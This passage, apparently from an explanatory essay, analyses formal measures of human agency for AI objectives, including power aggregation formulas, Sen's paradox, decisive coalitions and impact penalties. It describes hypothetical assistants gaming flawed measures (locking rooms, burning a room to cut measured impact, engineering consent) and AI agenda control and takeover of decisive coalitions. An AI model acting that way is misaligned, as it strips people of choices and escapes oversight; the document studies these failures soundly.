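Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximises the sum of both people's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which people must pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more points overall, but the user earned significantly fewer.

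The joint objective gives both people equal weight, and the researchers say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. The objective also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

### Adding up power across people

A plain sum treats a bit of power as equally important whoever has it. It would let the assistant take the bystander's last bit if the user gained two. Heitzig and Potham worry mainly about people who have little power, so they combine individual power differently:

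$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

The sum runs over all people $h$, and $I_h(s)$ is person $h$'s individual power in state $s$. A person with 0 bits of power adds 1 to the sum, and this contribution shrinks towards 0 as her power grows. The minus sign makes $P$ fall when the sum rises. The positive parameter $\xi$ controls how much extra weight the least powerful get.

| Power of the two people | Plain sum | $P$ with $\xi = 2$ |
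|---|---|---|
| 1 bit and 1 bit | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 bits and 1 bit | 3 | 1.68 |
| 3 bits and 0 bits | 3 | −0.02 |
| 10 bits and 0 bits | 10 | just below 0 |

Both methods count a change as an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses. But if one person has no power, $P$ stays below 0 no matter how much power the other has.

The formula follows from these axioms:

- Individualism and anonymity: only people's levels of power matter, and not who has which level.
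- Monotonicity: $P$ rises continuously with each person's power.
- Independence: a person who is equally powerful in two situations does not affect which is better.
- Disempowerment focus: adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing.
- Delay: discounting everyone's capabilities by the same factor does not change how situations compare.
- Inequality aversion: moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises $P$, as long as their order does not reverse.
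- Limited trade-off: some losses to one person outweigh any gain to another who started with equal power.
- Additivity: if there is only one person, and two parts of her world do not interact, the values of $P$ for the two parts add up.

The first four imply that $P$ is an increasing function of a sum, $\sum_h f(I_h)$, and that $f$ approaches 0 as a person's power grows without limit. Discounting all capabilities by the same factor lowers everyone's power by the same number of bits, so a uniform shift must not change the ranking. Only linear and exponential functions satisfy this. A linear $f$ gives the plain sum, which has no upper limit and is unaffected by inequality. A rising exponential rewards inequality. That leaves $f(I) = -2^{-\xi I}$, and additivity then requires the logarithm. Either inequality aversion or limited trade-off is enough for the proof, since each rules out the alternatives.

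The measure therefore favours whoever has less between people, but within one person's life the reliability axiom favours the goals she is already more likely to attain.

If $\xi$ is close to 0, the formula ranks situations for a fixed group of people almost the same way the plain sum does. If $\xi$ is very large, the ranking depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power.

### How well does the formula protect a person's last choice?

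One bit of power is roughly the ability to choose between two things and be sure of getting either. Heitzig and Potham prove that if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gains to $k$ others who start with 1 bit can make up for it, provided that

$$k \leq 2^{\xi} - 1.$$

At the start, all $k + 1$ people have 1 bit, so the sum inside the logarithm is $(k+1)\,2^{-\xi}$. Afterwards, the person with no power contributes 1 and the others each add a positive amount, so the sum is above 1. If $(k+1)\,2^{-\xi}$ is at most 1, the sum has risen and $P$ has fallen, no matter how much the others gained. Rearranging gives $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$, so $\xi = 2$ protects one person against up to three others.

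This protection weakens quickly in larger groups. With $\xi = 2$, these gains would be just enough to make up for her loss:

| Others who start with 1 bit | Gain each of them needs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | no gain is enough | none |
| 4 | 1 bit | 4 bits |
| 10 | 0.26 bits | 2.6 bits |
| 100 | 0.022 bits | 2.2 bits |

With a million other people, a gain of about two millionths of a bit each would be enough. An AI system with a million users could therefore take away one person's last choice in exchange for benefits too small for anyone else to notice. The formula strongly penalizes concentrating power in a few people, but it gives much less protection to a person whose loss is offset by small benefits to many others.

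A larger $\xi$ would extend the protection. To secure one person's last bit against any gains to 8 billion others, $\xi$ would have to be about 33. But with $\xi = 33$, the formula would also rate a terrible trade as an improvement, in which 7 billion people fall from 10 bits to 1 bit to raise one person from 0 bits to 0.1. The same parameter sets both how strongly the formula protects a person from losing her last choice and how much everyone else must give up to help her gain a little more.

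Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but suggest that the idea of minimal individual rights could justify it. People think that no majority, however large, may enslave one person for its own benefit. But such a right usually restricts what others may do to a person, and it does not oblige them to spend everything they have on raising her power. The formula does not make this distinction, so the loss of her last bit of power counts the same whether the assistant locked her door or failed to cure an illness.

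A separate rule against taking away anyone's last choices would fit the idea of rights better. The assistant could then use a moderate $\xi$ to decide how to share out help. However, the rule would need a baseline that distinguishes taking options away from not providing them, and the bystander in the corner shows how much depends on which baseline is chosen.

### Who is on the list?

In the grid experiment, the assistant that served only the user in effect counted only one person's agency. Adding the bystander changes what the assistant should do, so the choice of whose agency to count needs as much justification as the formula.

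The number of people matters too. With $\xi = 2$, two people with 1 bit each give $P = 1$. Adding a third person with 1 bit reduces $P$ to 0.42, since everyone on the list adds to the total disempowerment unless her power is unlimited. If a person's death removed her from the list, $P$ would rise. The modeller can prevent this by keeping the dead on the list with no power, but almost every birth would still lower $P$. The plain sum has the opposite bias, since it rises with every new person who has any power, even if everyone else ends up with less. Averaging over people would avoid both effects, but it would violate the disempowerment focus, because adding an all-powerful person would raise the average.

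Heitzig and Potham expect very large applications to raise problems of population ethics and of deciding who counts as human. They think their measure avoids the "utility monster" problem with adding up welfare, in which one person gets so much satisfaction from resources that a maximiser would give her everything. Capabilities run from 0 to 1 for everyone, so no single goal can count without limit. But a person whose goals the modeller listed in more detail would look more powerful, and so get less protection.

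The people affected could perhaps settle such matters together. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes building collective decisions into the development and deployment of AI, and treats a deployed AI system as a rule that turns many people's preferences into one choice. People could vote on $\xi$ this way, but not on who counts as a person, because someone would first have to decide who may vote.

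### Personal choices and unanimous wishes

Respecting people's choices can conflict with satisfying their wishes, even with only two people and complete information. Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). His example concerns a prude, a lewd man and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that many people considered obscene.

| | Best outcome | Middle | Worst |
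|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | nobody reads it | the prude reads it | the lewd man reads it |
| The lewd man | the prude reads it | the lewd man reads it | nobody reads it |

The prude would rather read the book himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy the prude's discomfort at having to read it even more.

Most people would accept that each man should decide what he himself reads. If the choice is between the prude reading the book and nobody reading it, the prude's preference should settle the matter, so nobody reading it is better. If the choice is between the lewd man reading it and nobody reading it, the lewd man should decide, so his reading it is better. It also seems reasonable that an outcome is better if everyone prefers it. Both men would rather the prude read the book than the lewd man. In terms of a utility function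 $u$, these judgements require

$$u(\text{prude}) > u(\text{lewd man}) > u(\text{nobody}) > u(\text{prude}),$$

which no numbers can satisfy. Sen's theorem is general. No method of ranking outcomes that avoids such circles for every possible set of preferences can respect unanimous wishes and also let at least two people each decide between even one pair of outcomes.

An AI system asked to do both would sometimes have to break one of its instructions, however much it knew about the two men. Suppose an assistant gives each man 2 points for his best outcome, 1 for the middle one and 0 for the worst, and maximises the total. The total is 3 if the prude reads the book, 2 if nobody does, and 1 if the lewd man does, so the assistant would push the prude to read it. If each man decided for himself, the lewd man would read it, which is the outcome with the lowest total.

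One response is to ignore preferences about other people's affairs. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, discusses the paradox together with these "nosy preferences". Without them, the prude doesn't want to read the book and the lewd man does, so there is no conflict. But people have good reasons to care about some of what others do, such as playing loud music at night. The assistant would need to know where each person's own affairs end, and it can't work that out from the preferences alone.

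Another response is to let people give up their rights by agreement. The prude could promise to read the book if the lewd man promises not to, and both would prefer this to the lewd man reading it. But once the prude has the book, he would rather put it down. The assistant must then decide whether to enforce his promise, as Alice's assistant had to decide whether to enforce her diet.

Empowerment and individual power do not depend on what the men currently want, so an assistant that maximised either would have reason to leave both choices open. It would accept a result that both men like less than another available one. That seems reasonable for the sake of letting people run their own lives, particularly if the assistant also helps them make a deal when they want one. Imposing the result they both prefer, without a deal, would take the decision away from them.

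### Power that people have only as a group

People also make decisions together, and individual scores can badly undervalue this. In a two-candidate election with 1,000,001 voters, one voter decides the result about 0.08% of the time if each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. Her capability for getting the candidate she wants is therefore 0.5004, compared with 0.5 if a coin toss chose the winner. With $\zeta = 2$, her power over the result is −0.998 bits with the election and −1 bit with the coin toss.

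An assistant could replace the election with a coin toss and give every voter 0.01 bits of extra choice in something unrelated, such as a few more television channels. Everyone's individual power would rise, so this would be an improvement by the plain sum and, for every value of $\xi$, by Heitzig and Potham's formula. Yet any 500,001 voters who agreed could have guaranteed the election result, while no group could influence the coin toss.

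Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could also measure the collective power of groups. A united majority has 1 bit of power over the election and −1 bit over the coin toss, so this measure would show a large loss. But a million voters form an enormous number of possible groups, and the modeller would have to decide which ones count.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, start with groups instead of individuals. Their model uses decisive coalitions, a concept the economist Kenneth Arrow introduced in *Social Choice and Individual Values*, as *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* recounts. A coalition is decisive if its members can determine the result whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if removing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

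The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. A committee that decides by majority vote shows why all three metrics are useful. The table uses the number of decisive coalitions as a simple summary of their distribution.

| Committee | Decisive coalitions | Size of minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions: only people / mixed / only AI |
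|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 16 | 3 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| Three people, after two lose their seats | 4 | 2 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 16 | 3 | 1 / 9 / 0 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 16 | 3 | 0 / 9 / 1 |
| One AI system decides, and four people only advise | 16 | 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 |

The second row shows fewer people taking part in decisions, which Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement. The next two rows show AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems become members of the deciding group. Once AI systems hold three of the five seats, people can no longer carry any decision by themselves. This change is visible only in the composition of the coalitions, because their number and size are the same as at the start.

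The third route is agenda control, where an AI system influences which options people can choose from. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three, because people would not know about the options the AI left out.

An AI system that sets the agenda can sometimes control the result even when it hides nothing, everyone votes freely and every option is on the ballot. Suppose three people rank options X, Y and Z. The first prefers X to Y to Z, the second Y to Z to X, and the third Z to X to Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. If they vote on two options at a time, the option that enters last always wins. To get X, the AI schedules Y against Z first. Y wins and then loses to X. To detect this, an auditor would have to count the power to set the agenda as part of the decision, along with the votes.

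Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The last row of the table is an example. But a five-person committee that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, made up of all five members. So we can't conclude from a single minimal coalition that humans have lost agency unless we also know who belongs to it.

Unanimity gives every member a veto but makes it hard for the committee to act. Under majority rule, 16 of the 32 possible groups of members can carry a decision, and under unanimity only one can. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, connects a group's low power to act with the difficulty of stopping public nuisances such as water pollution. Preserving collective agency therefore cannot simply mean giving each person more power to block decisions.

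Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave the end state. AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly and complex. The first reason follows from the model if "all choices" includes the choice of who decides. The other two are predictions about society that do not follow from the structure of the coalitions.

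The coalition model also describes what people could do, not what they do. Five people who approve every AI recommendation without reading it still form the same ten minimal coalitions. Coleman likewise warned that analysing the power that rules give people does not by itself predict their behaviour. Boudreaux would therefore also track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to estimate how new AI models affect human decision-making.

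### Gradual loss across a society

These changes do not require an AI system that seeks power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence through small increases in AI capabilities alone. They expect the main cause to be competition from machines in nearly every social role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*.

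Shared knowledge could erode in a similar way. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (MIT Stone Center, 2026) describes a model in which people's own efforts to learn also add to what everyone knows. Good answers from AI benefit each person but give her less reason to learn, so shared knowledge shrinks. In the model, moderately accurate AI can make people better off overall, while very accurate AI makes them worse off and can push a community past a tipping point.

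A sum of individual power could reflect this loss if it covered a long enough period and used a model of the world that included the link between private learning and public knowledge, because people would eventually be less able to attain their own goals. A longer period would not help in the same way with the election. Each voter's influence is tiny in every year, so an assistant that added up individual scores could keep trading elections for television channels.

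## How could a measure of agency enter a utility function?

Even with an agreed measure of agency, designers would have to decide how an AI system should weigh it against everything else people want. In a 2023 preprint, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew suggested one answer, an objective that adds an agency term to the human approval that an intent-aligned system already pursues.

### A formula that weights losses

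Mitelut and colleagues give each of a person's possible goals $g_i$ a value $f(g_i)$, and start from the total:

$$F = \sum_i f(g_i).$$

When the AI system acts, the values change to $f'(g_i)$. Goals that kept or gained value count in full, while a loss weight multiplies the new value of every goal that lost some. Mitelut and colleagues call this weight ζ, but we write it as $z$ because ζ already stands for the exponent in individual power. The updated total is

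$$K' = \sum_{f'(g_i)\,\geq\, f(g_i)} f'(g_i) \;+\; z \sum_{f'(g_i)\,<\, f(g_i)} f'(g_i).$$

The system picks the action that maximises $\mathbb{E}[H] + K$, where $H$ is human approval and $K$ is set to its updated value, $K'$. A weight below 1 makes a damaged goal count for less, and a negative weight makes it count against the action. Mitelut and colleagues claim that with this weighting, no gain has to outweigh a loss of agency.

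We test this on the four-room example, letting $f$ be the person's chance of reaching each room and approval be the chance that she gets her current wish. The table adds a milder version of DELIVER, in which the other three doors still open one time in ten if she tries them.

| Assistant's choice | Values for rooms 1 to 4 | $K'$ with $z = -1$ | Approval plus $K'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| STATUS QUO | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
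| DELIVER | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Milder DELIVER | 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| OPEN | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

The assistant repairs the doors, as we would hope. But the milder version of DELIVER scores lower than the complete one, because the weight multiplies what remains of a goal, not what the person lost. A completely destroyed goal contributes 0 whatever $z$ is, so DELIVER always gets a $K'$ of 1. The milder version gets $1 + 0.3z$, which is 0.7 when $z$ is −1 and −2 when $z$ is −10. A negative weight therefore gives the assistant a reason to completely destroy any goal it has damaged.

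The formula also fails to support the claim about gains. Suppose the assistant cannot repair the doors, and each opens with probability $p$. Doing nothing scores $p + 4p = 5p$, and DELIVER scores 2. The assistant will therefore choose DELIVER, which locks three rooms, whenever $p$ is below 0.4, whatever the value of $z$.

We can repair the ranking by penalising the drop itself:

$$K_{\text{drop}} = \sum_i f'(g_i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; f(g_i) - f'(g_i)\bigr).$$

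With $\lambda = 1$, DELIVER gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the milder version gets 1.3 − 1.2 = 0.1, so worse damage now scores worse. But gains can still outweigh losses. If the assistant cannot repair the doors, it locks three rooms when $p$ is below $2/(5+3\lambda)$, which is 0.25 for $\lambda = 1$ and about 0.06 for $\lambda = 10$. No finite $\lambda$ brings this threshold down to 0, so ensuring that no gain can outweigh a loss requires a different kind of rule.

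The abstract of the 2024 conference version, *Position*, still offers a formal definition that focuses on "forward-looking explicit agency evaluations". Better evaluations would not fix the preprint's formula, because the fault is in how it uses the values they produce.

### Five forms of objective

Let $U$ be the chance that the person gets her present wish, $A$ her agency score, and $A_0$ her agency score in a baseline situation. The table uses individual power for $A$ and STATUS QUO as the baseline. Individual power is 0 bits in STATUS QUO and DELIVER and 1.70 bits in OPEN.

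| Form | Rule | Assistant's choice | Its choice if it cannot repair the doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | maximise $U + wA$ | OPEN if $w$ is above about 0.059, otherwise DELIVER | DELIVER |
| Penalty | maximise $U - w\max(0, A_0 - A)$ | DELIVER | DELIVER |
| Hard constraint | maximise $U$ subject to $A \geq A_0$ | DELIVER | DELIVER |
| Strict priority | maximise $A$, and use $U$ only to break ties | OPEN | DELIVER |
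| Agency alone | maximise $A$ | OPEN | no preference |

The penalty and the constraint let the assistant lock the rooms even when it could have repaired the doors, although they sound more protective than the weighted sum. Both respond only to a fall below the baseline, and locking the rooms causes none when the measure is individual power. The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of form. With empowerment as the measure, DELIVER lowers empowerment by 1 bit, and the assistant chooses OPEN under all five forms, provided that $w$ is above 0.056 in the weighted sum and above 0.1 in the penalty. If repair is impossible, it chooses STATUS QUO under all five, though under the sum and the penalty it does so only if $w$ is above 0.5.

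A weighted sum sets an exchange rate between a person's power and her chance of getting what she wants, and it typically fails because the rate is bad. At $w = 0.059$, a bit of power is worth about 6 percentage points of that chance. This rate seems modest, but it becomes a problem when the assistant finds an easy way to raise the measure. For example, the useless switches on the toggle board could give her 300 bits of empowerment over 100 steps. At the same rate, those bits would be worth 17.7, while being certain to get what she wants is worth 1.

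A penalty has the same problem of weighing agency against her wishes, but only for losses of agency. It gives the assistant no reason to raise her agency above the baseline, so it suits a designer who wants agency preserved rather than increased. Suppose a fourth option carried her to room 1 if she wanted to go there and left the other doors sticking half the time. The assistant would prefer this option to repairing all four doors, because it is certain to satisfy her wish and doesn't reduce her agency below the baseline.

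A hard constraint can avoid prices altogether. The best-known version for this purpose is non-obstruction, proposed by Alexander Turner, who also worked on the POWER measure. It compares what a person could achieve with the AI system switched on and switched off, separately for each goal in a chosen set $\mathcal{G}$:

$$C^g(\text{on}) \geq C^g(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G}.$$

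DELIVER fails this test because it lowers her chance of reaching each of rooms 2, 3 and 4 from 0.5 to 0. OPEN and STATUS QUO pass, and the assistant picks OPEN because it is more likely to satisfy her wish. When repair is impossible, the assistant leaves the doors alone. The constraint on individual power failed here, but non-obstruction succeeds because a gain for room 1 cannot make up for a loss in room 3.

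A rule this strict can stop the assistant from acting. A repair that raised the figures for three doors to 0.9 but lowered the last from 0.5 to 0.49 would break it. This happens more often as the set of goals grows, and if the set included "the doors still stick tomorrow", the assistant could never repair anything. Non-obstruction therefore needs a list of goals worth protecting, and choosing that list is difficult.

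Strict priority goes wrong because her wish matters only when actions tie exactly, which rarely happens with a measure that varies continuously. In the earlier example, the assistant could make three doors work perfectly by sealing room 1. Her individual power would then be $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, which is less than under OPEN. But if the repaired doors worked less than 86.6% of the time, sealing room 1 would give her more power, and the assistant would do it. The reverse order, which is close to Salge and Polani's suggestion for robots with a main task, leads to DELIVER.

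An assistant that pursues only agency ignores her wish even when breaking ties. Suppose it can make one of the repaired doors to rooms 1 and 3 work 95% of the time and the other 85%. Her individual power is the same either way, so the assistant has no reason to give the better door to the room she is walking towards. Heitzig and Potham use this form, aggregating power over people, time and risk. Their working hypothesis is that a robot that ignores people's actual goals can be useful as well as safe. Designers don't have to set the weight of agency against another aim, but there is also no second aim to restrain the robot when the measure is flawed.

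Of the five forms, a constraint on each goal handles the example best, and it rules out paternalistic trade-offs between goals. It also depends most on its baseline.

### What should we compare her situation with?

Researchers studying side effects encountered the problem of baselines first. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) proposed making AI systems safe by limiting their effect on the world, so that even a very powerful system with a carelessly chosen goal, such as making paperclips, would make only a few more. This requires a definition of impact that leaves the system able to do something useful, even though every action changes the future in countless small ways.

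Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability, from 2018, measures impact by what an action closes off. It averages, over all states of the world, how much harder each has become to reach than it would have been in the baseline situation. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents as a way to limit an AI system's impact without first solving alignment, uses goals instead of states. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, gives its penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

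$$\frac{\sum_{i} \left| Q_i^*(s,a) - Q_i^*(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_{i} \left| Q_i^*(s,\varnothing) \right|}.$$

Each $Q_i^*$ is the most reward the system could expect to collect if it pursued reward function $i$ from then on, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing at this step. Increases and decreases in $Q_i^*$ both count as impact, which discourages the system from gaining power or improving itself. In Turner's experiments, the method led the system to act cautiously and preserve options in toy grid worlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules create elaborate patterns.

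Heitzig and Potham point out that both methods measure what the AI system itself could still do. If the assistant locked three rooms and kept the key, its own options would be intact, even though the person could no longer enter those rooms.

Replacing the system's prospects with hers creates another problem, because the penalty counts improvements as impact. Her chances under inaction are 0.5 for each of the four rooms, which add up to 2. DELIVER changes them by a total of 2, so its impact is 2/2 = 1. OPEN changes them by a total of 1.6, so its impact is 1.6/2 = 0.8. If the assistant maximises $U$ minus $k$ times the impact, it picks DELIVER when $k$ is below 0.5 and STATUS QUO when $k$ is above 0.5. All three options tie at 0.5, so no $k$ makes it prefer repairing the doors to both alternatives. A penalty that protects a person's agency should count only losses, as relative reachability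 does.

A loss still has to be measured against a baseline. The simplest is the status quo, meaning the person's situation before the assistant acted. Suppose a landlord is about to repair the doors, which would raise her chances from 0.5 to 0.9, and the assistant sends him away. Her chances are no lower than they were, so the status quo baseline shows no loss. This baseline also counts changes the assistant did not cause as losses. If she grows old and can no longer climb the stairs, it shows a loss of options even if the assistant never did anything.

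Comparing her situation with what it would have been if the assistant had done nothing handles both cases. However, if the measure also counts improvements as impact, an assistant that had put out a fire in room 3 could reduce its measured impact by burning the room down afterwards, since the room would have burned without its help.

Attainable utility preservation avoids this incentive by comparing each action with what would happen if the system did nothing from its present position. But earlier damage then becomes part of the baseline. If an assistant may reduce her chances by 1% at each step, compared with doing nothing, it can follow the rule for 100 steps and leave her with only 37% of her original chances. A designer could prevent this by keeping a running total of the losses.

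Non-obstruction uses a third baseline, the person without the assistant. This often gives the same answer as the inaction baseline, but the two can differ because even an idle assistant can affect what people do. For example, someone may leave a door unrepaired because she expects the assistant to fix it, when without an assistant she would have called a locksmith. The third baseline suits a single household robot. It makes less sense for AI systems that a whole economy relies on, since nobody knows what people would do if those systems had never existed, and switching them off today would leave people much worse off than they were before the systems arrived.

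What the person could achieve alone can also be too low a standard. An assistant that could easily raise her chances from 0.5 to 0.9 doesn't obstruct her by leaving them unchanged. Whether it has failed her depends on whether she was entitled to its help, which a measure of agency doesn't determine.

### Adding up power over time and risk

An assistant can also take agency away later, or create a risk of losing it. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine $P$, their measure of everyone's present power, over all future moments and all ways the future might go. For one possible course of events, their total is

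$$T = -\log_2 \sum_{u \geq t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}.$$

Here $\gamma_r$ is the robot's discount factor, and the positive parameter $\eta$ makes the formula favour steady power over power that comes and goes. Suppose there is one person, $P$ is her individual power, $\eta$ is 1, and we consider two moments without discounting. If she has 1 bit of power at both moments, $T$ is 0. If she has 2 bits at the first and none at the second, $T$ is −0.32. Even unlimited power at the first moment could not make up for having none at the second.

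This protection weakens over longer periods, as it does in larger groups. If she has 1 bit at each of 100 moments, gaining about 0.015 bits at each of the other 99 makes up for having no power at one.

Uncertainty adds one more step:

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\Bigl(\sum_{u \geq t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Bigr)^{\rho}\,\right].$$

The positive parameter $\rho$ controls how strongly the robot avoids risk. For a single moment with $\eta$ and $\rho$ both 1, a gamble with a 99% chance of 10 bits and a 1% chance of 0 bits has an average of 9.9 bits, but $L$ is only 6.5. A robot using this formula would give up more than a third of a person's power to remove a 1% chance of her losing it all.

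In both steps, the axioms allow three forms: a plain average or sum, one that favours variation, and one that penalises it. Heitzig and Potham choose the last because they want the robot to even out power over time and reduce uncertainty.

The parameter $\rho$ also shows how computation can influence a moral choice. Only with $\rho = 1$ can the robot calculate $L$ one step at a time, from the values of the states that might come next:

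$$-2^{-L(s)} = -2^{-\eta P(s)} + \gamma_r\,\mathbb{E}\left[-2^{-L(s')}\right].$$

The last term disappears when nothing happens after $s$. The equation has the same form as the equations for ordinary rewards, with $-2^{-\eta P}$ as the reward, so existing planning methods apply. Choosing a value other than 1 for the attitude to risk would mean giving up this convenience.

The order in which power is added up also matters. Heitzig and Potham add it up across people at each moment and then over time. Suppose that at each moment one of two people has 2 bits and the other has none. Since $P$ does not depend on who has which level of power, their formula gives the same score whether the two take turns or the same person is always powerless. In an appendix, they describe adding up each person's power over her life before comparing people. With $\rho = 1$ and a $\xi$ above 1, this would give taking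 turns a higher score. They prefer the first order partly because it gives a measure of humanity's power at each moment, which helps in comparing generations.

They also use that measure to define a constraint. An action is permissible if the future it leads to is, in expectation, at least as good as one in which human power stays at its present level forever:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-2^{-L(s')}\right] \geq \frac{-2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}.$$

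Within this limit, the robot could serve whoever is currently giving it instructions, for example by learning their goals in an assistance game. This would make it much closer to the assistants people want than a robot that pursued power alone. But Heitzig and Potham warn that such a constraint may be impossible to satisfy. If a drought will reduce everyone's power whatever the robot does, no action is permissible. A rule that instead compared each action with inaction would always permit doing nothing.

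### Why maximise only softly?

A robot that maximised $L$ would always take the action with the highest score. Heitzig and Potham make theirs choose at random, with better scores making an action more likely:

$$\pi_r(a) \propto 2^{\,\beta_r Q(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the long-term power, in bits, that the robot expects after action $a$, and $\beta_r$ sets how strongly it prefers higher scores. If we use individual power as $Q$ in the four-room example, the probabilities are:

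| $\beta_r$ | STATUS QUO | DELIVER | OPEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% | 62% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 94.4% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | above 99.99% |

The case for choosing this way is that the score is probably wrong somewhere. The robot's model of the world may contain errors, and Heitzig and Potham think their measure will almost certainly miss some subtle aspects of power. Full maximisation could drive those aspects to extremes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues more generally that estimation errors and badly specified objectives both lead a system to pursue something other than what its developers intended, and that limiting optimisation contains the resulting risk. The learning-free setting has no estimation errors, but the objective can still be badly specified.

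A soft policy sometimes chooses poor actions even when the measure is right. With $\beta_r = 1$, the robot locks three rooms almost one time in five. Poor choices become more likely when there are many poor options. If 100 actions scored 0 bits, the robot would repair the doors only about 3% of the time. The modeller could change this figure just by dividing the same actions into more or fewer options.

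Soft maximisation also gives little protection against large errors in the measure. Suppose the assistant can offer a panel of useless switches that its flawed measure scores at 10 bits. Even with $\beta_r = 1$, it would choose the panel over the three original options 99.5% of the time, because each extra bit doubles the odds. Soft maximisation works best when the measure is roughly right and the scores of good and bad actions are not far apart. A limit on the score or a constraint on particular losses would protect better against large errors.

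### Giving up agency on purpose

People often give up options deliberately. They sleep, make promises, hand over tasks and refuse life-sustaining treatment. An assistant that treated every loss of agency as a harm would have to interfere with ordinary life.

Sleep is the easiest case, at least for a measure that looks ahead. A sleeping person can do nothing for eight hours, so her empowerment over the next hour is 0. But if her goals can wait, they only become a little less attainable. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour and $\zeta = 2$, delaying every goal by eight hours reduces her individual power by 0.23 bits. Rest will also make her more capable, so an assistant that looked a day ahead would let her sleep. It would still have some reason to offer her a drug that replaced sleep, and under a maximising objective it would count her refusal as a loss.

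A promise gives up some options, but it can also open others. Someone who could not bind herself to repay a debt, for example, would find it hard to borrow money. A measure of agency that covers enough goals over a long enough time will include much of this benefit.

Handing over a task need not reduce her agency. Suppose the assistant carries her to whichever room she names. She does none of the walking, but she is certain to reach whichever of the four rooms she chooses, so her individual power is 2 bits, more than under OPEN.

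The case is harder if she asks the assistant to lock the other three rooms for good, perhaps so that they stop distracting her. Before she asks, her options are intact, because if she wanted room 3 she would not make the request. An assistant that does as she says therefore passes a non-obstruction test applied at that point. If the test is applied the next day, when she may want room 3 after all, the locked doors count as a loss. The objective must specify when the test applies, which determines whether her present or later wishes take priority. Alice's assistant had to make the same choice about her diet.

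Preserving agency and maximising it differ most sharply when a patient refuses treatment. Suppose a patient could attain any of 1,000 goals if she accepted treatment, and that dying without it is another possible goal. Before she decides, an assistant that will respect either answer gives her $\log_2 1001$ bits of power, and one that will treat her regardless gives her $\log_2 1000$, so the right to refuse adds 0.0014 bits. If she refuses, respecting her decision reduces her power by nearly 10 bits at every later moment of the life she would have had. An assistant that maximised her long-term power would therefore treat her against her will.

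Under non-obstruction, the assistant would not treat her by force, because that would make one of her goals unattainable. Leaving her alone takes nothing from her, since she would have refused and died if there had been no assistant. The agency preservation requirement applies to what the AI system does to people's agency, and people remain free to reduce their own. This is a good reason to constrain the system's actions where a person's own choices are at stake, even if a maximising objective is better at finding ways to help.

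An assistant could exploit an exception for voluntary losses by persuading her to ask for the rooms to be locked, so that the loss looked voluntary. The exception therefore needs a reliable test of whether her consent is her own, which raises the problems of changed preferences again. A cooling-off period would help against sudden persuasion, but less against an influence that had lasted for years.

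### Is the calculation possible?

Any of these objectives could require the AI system to predict what people would be able to do years from now under countless goals they don't have. Laidlaw and colleagues' building game alone has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A critic may reasonably object that no system could compute such a score, even if it is well defined.

Sampling makes a large number of goals easier to handle. Individual power depends on a sum of squared capabilities, and the average squared capability over 10,000 randomly chosen goals would typically be within 0.005 of the true average. If the true average were 0.25, the error in a person's estimated power would be about 0.03 bits. Heitzig and Potham also expect that sampling can approximate the sums and expected values in their formulas, and they plan to develop algorithms for worlds too large for exact calculation. If every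 state is a possible goal and the world's possible histories branch like a tree, they can also calculate individual power step by step without a separate sum over goals.

A system that samples goals must still predict how the person would pursue each one and how others would respond. Even in the learning-free setting, the consequences of known rules can be hard to calculate, as they are in chess. Chess programs play extremely well with approximate scores, so an exact calculation may be unnecessary here too. But a system that searches hard for high scores will tend to find cases where its approximation is too high. This is another reason to use a rough measure to rule out large losses instead of maximising it.

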